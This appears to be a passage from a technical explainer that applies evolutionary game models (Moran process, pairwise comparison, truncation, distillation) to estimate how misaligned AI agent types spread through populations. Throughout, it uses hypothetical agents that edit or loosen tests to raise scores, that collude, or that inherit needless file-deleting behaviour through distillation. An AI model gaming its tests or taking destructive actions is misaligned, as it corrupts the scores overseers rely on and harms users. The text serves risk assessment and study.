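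A more common difficulty is that the one-third rule assumes both weak selection and a large population, and the condition for above-neutral odds depends on which limit is taken first. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, analyse the Moran process with linear fitness. If selection becomes weak first and the population then becomes large, the main condition is a + 2b > c + 2d, which is the one-third rule written in payoffs. If the population becomes large first, the main condition is that b > d and a + b ≥ c + d. In the second case, a misaligned type that earns less than aligned agents while rare cannot have above-neutral odds, however well it does once common.

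In the collusion game, increasing the population from 100 to 1,000 is enough to make the two rules differ. At β = 0.1 in a population of 100, a lone colluder has about a 2.1 percent chance of taking over under both rules, roughly double the neutral 1 percent. In a population of 1,000 with the same payoffs and β, its chance is about five in 100,000 under fitness-proportional selection and two in 100,000 under pairwise comparison, compared with a neutral chance of one in 1,000. In both populations, selection works against colluders until they make up an eighth of the population, which is about 13 agents out of 100 but 125 out of 1,000.

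An assessor who relies on a weak-selection result needs to check both the selection intensity β and its product with the population size N. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* explicitly assumes that this product approaches zero.

### Where the approximations part

When payoffs have a stronger effect, the β² term becomes relevant, and the two rules differ in this term. Wu and colleagues find that, once β has been rescaled, any two imitation functions that depend on payoff differences agree up to and including the β² term. Fitness mappings can differ at that term. Under fitness-proportional selection, it has an extra part that depends on the payoffs themselves, so adding the same number to every score changes it. The extra part is multiplied by f′(0)² − f″(0), with fitness scaled so that f(0) = 1. This factor is zero for the exponential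 mapping but not for the linear one.

For the three agents, the expansions are

- ρ ≈ 1/3 + 0.11β − 0.24β² under pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, and
- ρ ≈ 1/3 + 0.11β − 1.07β² under fitness-proportional selection with linear fitness.

The colluder's odds drop below the benchmark sooner under fitness-proportional selection because the negative term is larger under that rule. Weak-selection universality therefore justifies ignoring the choice of rule when the β² term is negligible. It does not support a conclusion from a simulation run at β = 1 or β = 10, even if the same paper also reports that the rules agree at β = 0.01.

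### The one pair of rules that always matches

The exponential mapping and the Fermi function give equal odds because they produce the same γ at every count. *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different* (Wu, Bauer and colleagues, 2015) proves that no other pair does so for every game and every selection intensity. The proof assumes that imitation depends only on the payoff difference and that the imitation function satisfies g(z) + g(−z) = 1.

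1. "Every game" includes games with constant payoffs. For these, γ is the same at every count and ρ = 1/(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹). This falls steadily as γ rises, so two processes with equal odds must have equal γ.

2. Write x = βπ_A and y = βπ_B. Equal γ then means that f(x)/f(y) = g(x − y)/g(y − x). Since payoffs and β can take any value, this must hold for all x and y.

3. The right-hand side depends only on the difference x − y, so the left-hand side must as well. Let y exceed x by a very small amount h. The left-hand side is then approximately 1 − h f′(x)/f(x), and the right-hand side is approximately 1 − 2h g′(0)/g(0). So f′(x)/f(x) equals the constant λ = 2g′(0)/g(0) at every x. Only an exponential function grows at a constant relative rate, which gives f(x) = f(0) exp(λx).

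4. Substituting this into the equation of the second step gives g(z)/g(−z) = exp(λz). Together with g(z) + g(−z) = 1, this leaves only g(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−λz)), the Fermi function.

The constant f(0) cancels out of every ratio, and λ only changes the units of β.

The two rules can still agree in particular cases without contradicting the theorem, as they did for the coding agents with constant scores of 11 and 10 when pairwise comparison used β = ln 1.1.

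The condition g(z) + g(−z) = 1 implies that an agent switches half the time when the two payoffs are equal. Agents in real systems may well switch less often. If agents ignore half of all comparisons and otherwise follow the Fermi function, the process slows down but the odds do not change. More generally, the 2015 paper allows any function h(z)/(1 + exp(−λz)) where h(z) = h(−z), as long as the whole function is increasing and stays between 0 and 1. To test for a match with exponential fitness, an assessor should therefore measure how often agents switch towards a higher scorer relative to how often they switch towards a lower one, not the overall rate of switching.

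The two processes can differ even when the odds of takeover are equal. In the preprint of the paper, Wu and colleagues also compare the average change in the number of mutants per step, T⁺(i) − T⁻(i). No fitness-proportional rule matches a difference-based imitation rule on this quantity in every game, because under fitness-proportional selection it depends on the population's average fitness. For example, in a population of a hundred, a misaligned type with twice the fitness of its peers grows about three times as fast under fitness-proportional selection as under the matching imitation rule when it is rare, and about one and a half times as fast when it is common.

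### Imitation that depends on both payoffs

Linear fitness has no matching imitation rule that depends only on payoff differences. It does have one if the focal agent can take both payoffs into account. Let the focal agent adopt the role model's type with probability

f(role model) / [f(focal agent) + f(role model)]

which is the role model's share of the pair's total fitness. The ratio of losses to gains is then f_B/f_A, exactly as in fitness-proportional selection, for any positive and increasing f. The 2015 paper shows that this is the only such rule within a broad family, in which agents first transform each payoff and then compare the transformed values, again with the two switching probabilities adding up to one.

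Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, use this rule as their standard form of pairwise comparison and note that it becomes the Fermi function when fitness is an exponential function of payoff. They prefer the exponential mapping partly because it sets no upper limit on selection strength and reduces to the linear mapping when selection is weak.

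In the three-agent game with linear fitness and β = 1, a lone colluder has fitness 2 and each aligned agent has fitness 3. Under the new rule, an aligned agent that looks at the colluder joins it with probability 2/5, and a colluder that looks at an aligned agent gives up colluding with probability 3/5, so the ratio of giving up to joining is 1.5. With two colluders, each colluder has fitness 6 and the aligned agent has fitness 3, so the ratio is 0.5. A lone colluder's odds of taking over are therefore 0.308, the same as under fitness-proportional selection, whereas the Fermi function gives 0.259.

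In a well-mixed population with two types, the misaligned agent's odds of taking over depend on the function that converts a pair of scores into relative chances of copying. With the same function, the odds are the same whether the company shuts one agent down and copies another or lets one agent adopt another's habits. Two imitation rules with different functions can differ as much as an imitation rule and a fitness-proportional one.

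A model's name is a poor guide to that function. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) reports using a Moran process, but its update step picks a random individual and a random role model and applies the Fermi function. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (2025) also calls a pairwise comparison with the Fermi function a Moran process. Someone who reproduced these models as fitness-proportional selection would get the same takeover odds with exponential fitness, but could get quite different odds with linear fitness, which much of the early work on the Moran process assumed.

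### Strong selection

As β grows, the Fermi function and linear fitness lead to different kinds of limit. Under the Fermi function, each product in the formula for ρ equals exp(−β × running total), where the running total is the sum of the misaligned type's leads up to that count. If the total is negative at any count, that term grows without bound and ρ tends to 0. If the total is positive at every count, all the terms except the initial 1 tend to 0 and ρ tends to 1. If the total is never negative but equals zero at j counts, ρ tends to 1/(j + 1). The 2015 paper concludes that the limit can take only N + 1 values.

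With linear fitness and positive payoffs, the ratio (1 + βπ_B)/(1 + βπ_A) tends to π_B/π_A as β grows. An aligned agent that scores twice as much as a misaligned one is at most twice as fit, however large β is. The limit of ρ can be any number between 0 and 1, and chance still affects the outcome.

Under strong selection, the two rules can therefore differ in whether they favour the mutant, as well as in how much. The 2015 paper gives a game for ten agents in which the mutant's odds first rise with β under both rules. With linear fitness they keep rising towards a limit, but with the Fermi function they later fall to zero. A similar difference appears in the collusion game if a colluder earns 1.8 instead of 1 from an aligned partner. A lone colluder is then only 0.2 points behind, and two colluders earn 5.4 each. As β grows, the lone colluder's odds tend to 0.396 with linear fitness, well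 above the neutral 0.333. With the Fermi function they still tend to 0, because even a small deficit becomes decisive.

One well-known result seems to point the other way. Della Rossa, Dercole and Vicini (2017), in *Extreme Selection Unifies Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite and Infinite Populations*, classify games between pairs of agents by whether each type can invade the other, whether each has above-neutral takeover odds, and whether takeovers are faster or slower than in the neutral case. Seven classes are possible in finite populations, leaving aside exact ties and treating two games as the same if they differ only in which type is called A. When selection is strong enough, only three remain, and they are the same three under the Moran process and pairwise comparison:

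- One type invades and quickly takes over, and the other does neither.
- Each type can invade the other, and one of them slowly takes over.
- Neither type can invade, and both have below-neutral odds of taking over.

The two processes agree because of the functions chosen for them. The paper pairs exponential fitness with the Fermi function, so γ(i) is exp(−βL(i)) under both, and the takeover odds are equal at every selection intensity. Vicini chose these two functions in the 2015 thesis of the same title, from which the article grew, because linear fitness can limit the strength of selection. The result therefore depends on this pairing and doesn't show that the choice of rule stops mattering under strong selection.

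According to Della Rossa and colleagues, the basic relations between invasion and takeover hold for any increasing fitness or imitation function. The reduction to three classes also requires that, whenever a type is ahead, its chance of losing a member becomes negligible compared with its chance of gaining one as β grows. For the Moran process, this means the fitness mapping must grow faster than any polynomial, which excludes the linear mapping.

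Two processes can place a game in the same class and still give very different odds, because the classes depend only on whether the odds are above or below 1/N. In the original collusion game, neither type can invade the other, and leaving speed aside, the game belongs to the third class with both linear fitness and the Fermi function. With linear fitness, as β grows, a lone colluder's odds of taking over tend to 0.263, and a lone aligned agent's odds of winning back a colluding population tend to 0.211. With the Fermi function, both tend to zero.

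In games where each type can invade the other, the choice of function can also determine which is more likely to take over. Suppose a misaligned agent exploits aligned partners and earns 10 from each, but earns nothing from another exploiter. An aligned agent earns 7 from an exploiter and 8 from another aligned agent. In a population of three, a lone exploiter averages 2.5 more than the aligned agents (10 to 7.5), and two exploiters average 2 less than the aligned agent (5 to 7). These differences sum to 0.5 in the exploiter's favour, so with the Fermi function or exponential fitness, a lone exploiter's chance of taking over tends to 1 as β grows, and a lone aligned agent's tends to 0. With linear fitness, the ratios of aligned to exploiter fitness in these two populations tend to 0.75 and 1.4, whose product is 1.05. The lone exploiter's chance then tends to 0.357 and the lone aligned agent's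 to 0.375, so the aligned type has a slight advantage.

Della Rossa and colleagues also separate very strong selection from the extreme case in which the type with the higher payoff always reproduces or is always imitated. In that case the exploiters can't lose their last member, because a lone exploiter has the higher payoff, and the aligned agents can't lose theirs either, so neither type ever takes over. The exploiter's odds approach 1 as β increases but are 0 in the extreme case, so a simulation that always picks the higher-payoff type can't safely replace one with a large β.

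Their simulations suggest that the three-class result has limited use in real assessments. They generated 100,000 random games with payoffs between 0 and 1 and classified each at many population sizes and selection intensities. In groups of 10 to 1,000, the intensity had to be around 10,000 to rule out two of the other four classes. At that intensity, an agent would copy a role model whose payoff was just 0.001 higher than its own more than 99.99 percent of the time.

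## Identifying the rule that a copying system follows

Few real copying systems follow either rule exactly. Before calculating any odds, an assessor has to establish how the system chooses which agents to copy. The best evidence is the code or a paper's algorithm listing, because summaries simplify. For example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present a coding agent that rewrites its own code in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They describe the choice of parents in the main text as "roughly proportional" to score, but the formula in their appendix is an S-shaped function of the score, divided by a number that grows with the agent's number of offspring.

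Five questions cover most of what the calculation needs.

1. Which agent does the system copy? A weighted draw from the whole population resembles fitness-proportional selection. A comparison of two agents resembles pairwise comparison.
2. Which agent does it remove or overwrite? The Moran process removes one at random. A system that removes low scorers selects twice, and a system that never removes anything cannot produce a takeover in the strict sense.
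3. Do scores count as ratios, differences or ranks? Adding a constant to all scores affects the Moran rule and multiplying them affects the Fermi rule, as *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) notes, but neither matters to a rule that uses only ranks, as long as the multiplier is positive. Someone with access to the copying code can try both changes on a single saved set of scores.
4. How many agents change at once? The formula for ρ covers only changes of one, so larger steps need a simulation or a different formula.
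5. What does the copy inherit? A habit stored in the weights does not spread through a system that copies only prompts.

### Copying only when the other agent is better

Population-based training runs many neural networks in parallel and periodically lets weak ones copy strong ones. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) tried several versions of the copying step. In one, called binary tournament, each network picks another at random and copies its weights and hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) only if the other's score is better.

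This rule is pairwise comparison in which an agent never copies a lower scorer. If the misaligned type scores higher however many members it has, it can never lose a member, so T⁻(i) is zero, every ratio γ(i) is zero, and ρ = 1. The coding agent with the one-test lead would be certain to take over, compared with a 9 percent chance under fitness-proportional selection.

An agent that misbehaves only where it isn't graded can score the same as the others. Under the two standard rules, its chance of taking over a population of N agents is then 1/N. If agents never copy others with equal scores, it neither spreads nor disappears. In practice, scores fluctuate between evaluations, so it can still do either by chance.

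It matters whether agents compare average scores or the results of single tasks. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) analyses a rule in which agents copy only more successful agents, with a probability proportional to the difference in their scores, and each agent's score comes from one game. In the three-agent exploiter game from the previous section, neither type can take over if agents copy only those with higher average scores. If they compare single games instead, each of two exploiters earns 10 half the time, and the aligned agent, which earns 7, may then copy it. A lone exploiter always earns 10 and cannot disappear, so exploiters are certain to take over eventually.

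Jaderberg and colleagues also used a stricter comparison for game-playing agents and translation models. A network copies another only if the other's average is higher by a statistically significant margin. For the game-playing agents, the test uses the last ten rewards. This makes copying a worse network rarer, but networks often don't copy one that is only slightly better.

Neither standard model covers two features of population-based training. Each network keeps learning between comparisons, and each copy receives altered hyperparameters, so mutation accompanies copying. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that pure imitation cannot introduce a strategy that is absent from the population. In one experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues let networks copy hyperparameters without weights. In that version, a test-editing habit learned in the weights would not spread by copying, however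 well the network scored.

### Truncation by rank

In the truncation version of population-based training, the system ranks all the networks. Each network in the bottom 20 percent copies a random member of the top 20 percent, and the others don't copy. Jaderberg and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than binary tournament for training image generators.

The size of an agent's lead matters only if it moves the agent's rank across one of the two cut-offs. Suppose 40 agents are updated in rounds. The bottom eight copy from the top eight, and the 24 in between neither spread nor disappear. A misaligned agent that edits tests to rise from 30th to 20th place gains nothing that round, but one that rises from ninth to eighth can start to spread.

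Agents in the middle of the ranking are not safe for long, though. If every copy scores the same as its source and no agent improves in any other way, an agent in 20th place drops to 28th after one round, because eight copies of better agents now rank above it. After the second round it is 36th, and in the third it copies one of the top eight and its type disappears.

A lone misaligned agent that stays ahead of everyone else is certain to take over, as it is under binary tournament selection. Each of the bottom eight agents copies it with probability 1/8, so the number of misaligned agents rises on average from one to two in the first round. There is a 34 percent chance that none of the eight copies it, but it then stays at the top and can be copied in the next round.

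The share of the population that a system replaces is a setting, and papers can misreport it. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) compares truncation values of 10, 25 and 50 and finds 25 slightly better. It attributes the value of 25 to Jaderberg and colleagues, but their paper gives 20 percent.

Selection among language-model agents can be harsher. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had twelve agents play a game of giving and receiving resources. The six richest survived to the next generation, joined by six new agents. If each new agent had copied one survivor at random, this would be truncation at one half, with no middle group. But each new agent wrote its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies in its prompt, so it could blend several or misread one, and it had no single parent.

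### Softmax selection and whole generations

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates a population of models in which some hold beliefs that score well on an alignment test but do harm. The simulation picks parents for the next generation by roulette-wheel selection. Each model's chance of being picked is exp(β × score) divided by the sum of exp(β × score) over all models, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. This is fitness-proportional selection with an exponential payoff-to-fitness mapping, the only version that always gives the same odds as the Fermi function when agents change one at a time.

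In Eicher's simulation, each generation replaces the whole previous one at once, as in the Wright–Fisher model. A mutant with no advantage still has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of size N, but a slightly advantageous one is about twice as likely to take over as in the Moran process. For a population of 100 and a fitness advantage of 10 percent, *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* gives a takeover probability of 17.6 percent, while the Moran process gives 9.1 percent. The coding agent in our example has this advantage because it scores 11 and the others score 10.

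This is because replacing agents one at a time adds more random variation. Let x be the misaligned type's share of the population. N single replacements raise x by about as much as one full generation does. For a nearly neutral type, however, the variance of the change in x is about 2x(1−x)/N over N single replacements and x(1−x)/N over one generation. Under the Moran process, agents differ by chance in how long they last as well as in how often the system copies them. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* also derives a large-population limit with twice the variance of the Wright–Fisher limit.

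The factor of two is a special case, because the odds of takeover depend on how unevenly chance distributes copies among agents of equal fitness. In *Bounds for survival probabilities*, a mutant with a 10 percent advantage in a population of 1,000 has an 18 percent chance of taking over if the variance in the number of copies per agent equals the mean. The chance rises to 33 percent if the variance is half the mean and falls to 4 percent if it is five times the mean. A company that gives every chosen agent one copy therefore faces different odds from a company that occasionally picks one agent and makes fifty copies of it, even if both draw with the same weights.

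### Removing low scorers

Many organisations would shut down their worst agents as well as copy their best. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2009) models this by changing the removal step of the Moran process. The system draws an agent to copy with weight exp(βπ), where π is its payoff, and an agent to remove with weight exp(−βπ).

For the misaligned type to gain a member, the first draw must pick a misaligned agent and the second an aligned one. For it to lose a member, both draws must go the other way. Dividing the chance of a loss by the chance of a gain gives one factor of exp(−β × lead) from copying and another from removal, so

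γ(i) = exp(−2β(π_A − π_B))

Selective removal thus has the same effect on the odds as doubling β. With β = ln 1.1 and 100 agents, selective removal raises the misaligned type's odds of taking over from 9.1 to 17.4 percent if that type leads by one test, and lowers them from about seven in a million to about one in a billion if that type trails by one. Shutting down low scorers therefore protects against takeover only if the score penalises the misbehaviour.

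Altrock and Traulsen allow selection to have different intensities in the draws for copying and removal, and the exponent then contains their sum. A system that copies at random but removes selectively therefore gives the same odds as one that copies selectively and removes at random. An assessor who looks only at how a company picks agents to copy could miss selection that happens only at removal.

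### Archives, users and prompts

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and builds an archive. At each iteration, the system draws a few parents, each parent modifies its own code, and the new agents join the archive if they run and can still edit code. For an agent with score α between 0 and 1 and n working children, the weight in the draw is

[1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5)))] × 1/(1 + n)

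The first factor converts each agent's score into a weight and does not compare pairs of agents, although its formula resembles the Fermi function. The system therefore uses fitness-proportional selection, with an S-shaped mapping from score to weight. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the weight by about 2.5, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds only 8 percent. The second factor favours agents with few offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working children is less likely to become a parent than a childless one that solves 30 percent. Agents with a perfect score cannot become parents, so an agent that cheated its way to 100 percent would leave no further descendants.

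Nothing ever leaves the archive, so the original type can't die out and the odds of complete takeover are zero. A more useful measure is the misaligned type's share of the total weight, which is the chance that the next parent belongs to it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that always branches from the best agent instead. In that variant, a cheating agent with the top score would be the parent of every later agent until one of them scored higher. The variant scored 39.7 percent on a standard set of coding tasks, compared with 50.0 percent for the original system, so developers have a reason besides safety to avoid it.

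The underlying language model stays frozen in these experiments, and only the surrounding code changes. All the agents share any habit in the model's weights, so selection can't act on it, but a habit in the code can spread. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a successor system on coding, paper review and other tasks. This system also chooses parents in proportion to their performance and in inverse proportion to their number of working children, but its agents can also rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves. The main experiments kept the method of choosing parents fixed, while preliminary ones explored improving it automatically. If a system can change that method, the update rule at the end of a run may differ from the one in the original code.

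People can also do the copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who run AI assistants and switch when someone else's does better. The rule is pairwise comparison with the Fermi function and β = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so even with the largest possible lead, a user switches to the better assistant only 73 percent of the time. Selection can still be strong over a whole takeover. If one user switched at a time and the misaligned type kept a lead of 0.1, its chance of taking over would be 9.5 percent, about 49 times the neutral benchmark.

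The users copy which model someone runs and whether its instructions are selfish or collective, but not the strategy the assistant wrote for itself, which they generally can't see. The Fermi function here is an assumption, not a measurement of real users. Users who read a public leaderboard, for instance, would all compare themselves with the same few top models, which is closer to truncation selection.

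Evolutionary prompt search keeps a population of prompts, scores them on a task and uses a language model to rewrite the better ones. The update rule varies between programs. If the program draws two prompts and replaces the worse with a rewritten version of the better, the rule is a binary tournament. If it keeps the best half, the rule is truncation. Under either rule, rewriting can remove or add a hidden instruction, so the prompts need checking after each rewrite.

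| System | Closest rule | Main departures |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, binary tournament | Pairwise comparison with extremely strong selection | Never copies a lower scorer; agents keep learning |
| Population-based training, truncation | Neither; selection by rank | Leaves the middle 60 percent alone |
| Top-half survival in Vallinder and Hughes | Neither; selection by rank | Replaces six of twelve at once; new agents may blend strategies |
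| Softmax selection in Eicher | Fitness-proportional, exponential mapping | Replaces the whole generation |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor | Fitness-proportional choice of parents | Removes nobody; favours agents with few children |
| Switching users in Willis and colleagues | Pairwise comparison, Fermi function | Copies the model and instructions, not the strategy |
| Evolutionary prompt search | Tournament or truncation, depending on the program | Rewrites each copy |

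### Copying through another agent's outputs

A company may make a new agent by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student may inherit the teacher's type fully, weakly or not at all. It may still inherit a misaligned type after the company filters out the bad outputs, because traits can pass through data that seem unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

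Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder actions would do. They had it carry out safe tasks, discarded every record that mentioned deletion, and trained students on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, versus 1.2 percent for the original model. The terse style of the training data explains part of the increase, since students of a control teacher that had learned the same style with reversible actions reached 6.9 percent. In a second test, where agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, the figures were 24.9 percent for students of the deleting teacher and 4.9 percent for students of the control.

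Inheritance also varied widely across the three training runs behind the 35.5 percent average, at 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. When the teacher deleted things only after a trigger phrase, its students inherited none of the behaviour, although the teacher had learned it unevenly. Transfer was much stronger when the data showed the preference openly. The filter left reversible actions in the data, and students of a teacher that preferred them chose them in 82.7 percent of cases where deletion was correct, compared with 1.0 percent for the original model.

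Inheritance rates vary at least as much across other models and traits. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) gave teacher models a favourite animal, actor or politician and trained student models on number sequences or chess moves that the teachers produced. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a control student. Students based on the Ministral model showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the control did. The models in the two studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so an assessor can't assume that their inheritance rates apply to a much larger system.

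If inheritance is partial, let q be the probability that the student of a misaligned teacher is misaligned. The effect of q depends on which model the student starts from. Suppose the company fills each vacancy with a clean base model trained on the chosen agent's outputs. Some students of misaligned teachers are then aligned, and in a large population the misaligned type grows from small numbers only if q times its relative fitness exceeds one. A fitness advantage of 10 percent is not enough if one student in ten fails to inherit the misalignment, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. With twice the fitness of its peers and the same q, the type would grow, but only to about 80 percent of the population, because misaligned teachers would keep producing some aligned students.

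If existing agents instead train on a role model's outputs, a misaligned agent that learns from another misaligned agent presumably stays misaligned. Only converting aligned agents becomes harder, so each ratio γ is divided by q. For 100 agents under pairwise comparison with β = ln 1.1, a one-test lead and q = 0.9, the odds of takeover fall from 9.1 to 0.6 percent, which is below the neutral 1 percent. This assumes that misaligned agents learn aligned behaviour perfectly. If learning aligned behaviour also fails one time in ten, the two effects cancel and the odds return to 9.1 percent.

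A single q is a simplification, because students can be misaligned to different degrees. A student that deletes files in 9 percent of ambiguous cases and one that does so in 60 percent are different types, with different scores and perhaps different students of their own. The assessor can model several types or set a threshold above which an agent counts as misaligned. An assessor who sets a threshold should check whether the answer depends on it.

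### Estimating the rule from logs

When the code is unavailable, or people decide which agents to copy, the assessor has to infer the rule from records. A useful log contains every agent's score at the time of each decision, which agent was copied, which was removed, and the comparisons that led to no change. Without those comparisons, the assessor can't distinguish a copier that often declines to copy from one that had few opportunities.

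Removal is the easiest part to check. It is random if the removed agents' ranks are spread evenly over the population, but if those ranks cluster at the bottom, the system selects at removal too.

For systems that draw parents from the whole population, the assessor can fit several formulas to the same decisions, such as weights proportional to score, to exp(β × score) or to a function of rank, and compare how probable each makes the observed choices. The data must include populations with different score levels, because formulas that agree at one level can differ at another. Given a choice between scores of 10 and 11, a score-proportional draw picks the higher 52.4 percent of the time, and so does an exponential draw with β = ln 1.1. With scores of 100 and 101, the score-proportional draw falls to 50.2 percent and the exponential draw stays at 52.4 percent. About 1,700 choices between 10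 and 11 are needed to bring the margin of error down to the 2.4-point departure from chance.

For pairwise comparison, β can be calculated from how often agents switch towards higher scorers relative to lower ones. Suppose agents switched in 120 of 400 cases where the role model was two tests ahead, and in 80 of 400 where it was two tests behind. The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, so β = ln(1.5)/2, or about 0.20. If the Fermi function holds, the logarithm of this ratio should rise linearly with the gap in scores. If agents never switch towards a lower scorer, the rule is closer to "copy if better".

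Estimating β from the upward switches alone would give the wrong answer here. Agents switched to a better role model only 30 percent of the time, and putting p = 0.3 into the formula ln(p/(1−p))/d gives a negative β, as if agents preferred to copy less successful role models. The formula assumes that agents respond to every comparison, but these agents ignored half of them.

With 800 comparisons, the 95 percent range for β is about 0.08 to 0.33, so an agent with a one-test lead in a population of 100 has between an 8 and 28 percent chance of taking over. The central estimate is 18 percent.

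Without records of who copied whom, records of behaviour can make independent choices look like imitation. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment designed to identify the update rules people use. In another experiment, described in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, about 75 percent of players' actions matched the previous action of their highest-scoring neighbour. But defecting was nearly always the highest-scoring action, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating the best. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports a similar figure of over 70 percent and warns that, with only two actions to choose from, chance can look like imitation. Coding agents that each learned to edit tests from their own rewards would also appear to be copying one another.

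An assessor can test the copying rule in a sandboxed version of the system, without running a misaligned agent. The assessor gives some agents a harmless marker, such as a tag in the memory file that every copy receives, and adds a known bonus to their scores. If agents change one at a time, the assessor can then estimate γ(i), the ratio of how often the number of marked agents falls to how often it rises when i agents are marked, without assuming a particular rule. Repeating the test with the same bonus but higher scores overall shows whether the system responds to differences between scores or to their ratios.

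## When agents are retrained on their own experience or follow the majority

Under both standard rules, a type spreads only from agents that already have it, but an agent retrained on its own rewards can change type without copying anyone. Suppose the company fine-tunes each of its hundred coding agents on the tasks that agent has just done, using the number of passing tests as the reward. Any of them may discover that editing the tests increases its reward. Twenty may discover this in the same week, and if the company removes them, others may discover it the week after.

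The probability that one mutant's descendants fill the population is then no longer meaningful, because misaligned agents need not descend from that mutant, and neither a fully aligned nor a fully misaligned population is permanent. An assessor can instead measure misaligned agents' long-run share of the population, or how long they take to reach a dangerous share.

If agents learn independently, the expected misaligned share settles at u/(u + w), where u is the probability that a round of retraining turns an aligned agent misaligned and w is the probability of the reverse. With u at 2 percent and w at 1 percent, a population that starts fully aligned is expected to be half misaligned after 46 rounds and two thirds misaligned in the long run, regardless of its size. In a population of a hundred, the long-run chance that all agents are misaligned at the same moment is only about two in a billion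 billion, so an assessor who looked only for a complete takeover would miss the widespread misalignment.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic rules

In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl distinguish rules under which agents look at others from rules under which they look only at themselves. A purely extrinsic rule meets three conditions:

- The chance that an agent changes type depends only on payoffs in the current population.
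- An agent is more likely to adopt a type when the agents that already have it earn more, and no more likely to adopt it when any other agent, including itself, earns more.
- The rule has no built-in preference for either type.

Fitness-proportional selection and pairwise comparison with the Fermi function are both purely extrinsic. Under a purely intrinsic rule, an agent becomes less likely to change type as its own current payoff rises, and other agents' payoffs have no effect. Such a rule also has no built-in preference. The paper studies two intrinsic rules.

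Under the **aspiration** rule, an agent compares its payoff π with a target A and switches to the other type with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(π − A))). An agent below its target switches more than half the time, even if the other type would do worse.

Under **introspection**, the agent compares its payoff with what it would earn if it alone switched strategies. It switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gain)), where the gain is its payoff after switching minus its current payoff.

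Both intrinsic rules can bring back a type that has died out, but the extrinsic rules can do so only through mutation. *The Cooperation Ceiling* therefore adds mutation to all four rules and compares each type's long-run share of the population instead of its odds of taking over.

### The ceiling on cooperation

The paper's main theorem concerns games with two types, cooperators and defectors, in which every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mixed population. If the rule is purely extrinsic and mutation is equally likely in both directions, cooperators cannot make up more than half of the population on average in the long run. The theorem also requires that, when all payoffs are equal, the payoff level does not matter and starting with more cooperators does not lead to fewer after the next step. The Moran process and pairwise comparison both meet this requirement.

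The proof compares the real process with one in which everyone in a mixed population earns the same amount, set to the lowest payoff that any defector earns in the real process. This raises the cooperators' payoffs and lowers or preserves the defectors', so under an extrinsic rule it can only help cooperation. With equal payoffs and equal mutation, the two types are interchangeable and each has a long-run share of one half. The real process is no more favourable to cooperators at any step, so their long-run share is at most one half.

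The paper tested this with a public goods game, in which each of N agents decides whether to contribute to a pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all the agents, including those that gave nothing. Defectors always earn more than cooperators because they receive the same share without contributing. But if r is greater than N, an agent that contributes gets back more than it put in, so any defector would earn more by switching to cooperation.

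Cooperation never exceeded one half in any of the 28,000 parameter settings tested for each extrinsic rule. Under each intrinsic rule, it exceeded one half in 36 percent of settings. All of these had r greater than N, and they made up 90 percent of the settings with r greater than N. For introspection, the remaining 10 percent were the settings with β = 0, where payoffs have no effect and cooperation is exactly one half. These calculations covered populations of two to eight agents. In simulations of up to 100 agents, cooperation stayed below one half under the extrinsic rules. When r was greater than N, it clearly exceeded one half under introspection, but only slightly under aspiration.

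The "cooperators" in this theorem can be the misaligned agents. Suppose ten coding agents share one test suite. An agent that loosens the tests loses 2 points' worth of time but raises every agent's score, including its own, by 3 points. In the public goods game, this means it contributes 2 and r is 15. Honest agents always score 2 points more than agents that loosen tests, so a copying system selects against loosening them. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1 and rare, equal mutation, the misaligned type's long-run share is about one in 66 million. But an agent that starts loosening tests raises its own score by a net 1 point, so under introspection with the same β, 73 percent of the agents would be loosening tests at any given time.

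An evaluator who compared the two types' scores would find that the misaligned type scored lower and could wrongly conclude that training would remove it. Where agents learn individually, the evaluator also needs to measure how an agent's score changes when it alone changes its behaviour.

Real systems can combine both kinds of rule. In population-based training, for example, networks learn between rounds of copying. *The Cooperation Ceiling* calculates the level of cooperation among eight agents when some follow the Moran process and the others use introspection. When r is greater than N, cooperation rises above one half if enough agents are introspective, and stronger selection among the Moran agents increases the number needed.

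### Reinforcement learning and the replicator equation

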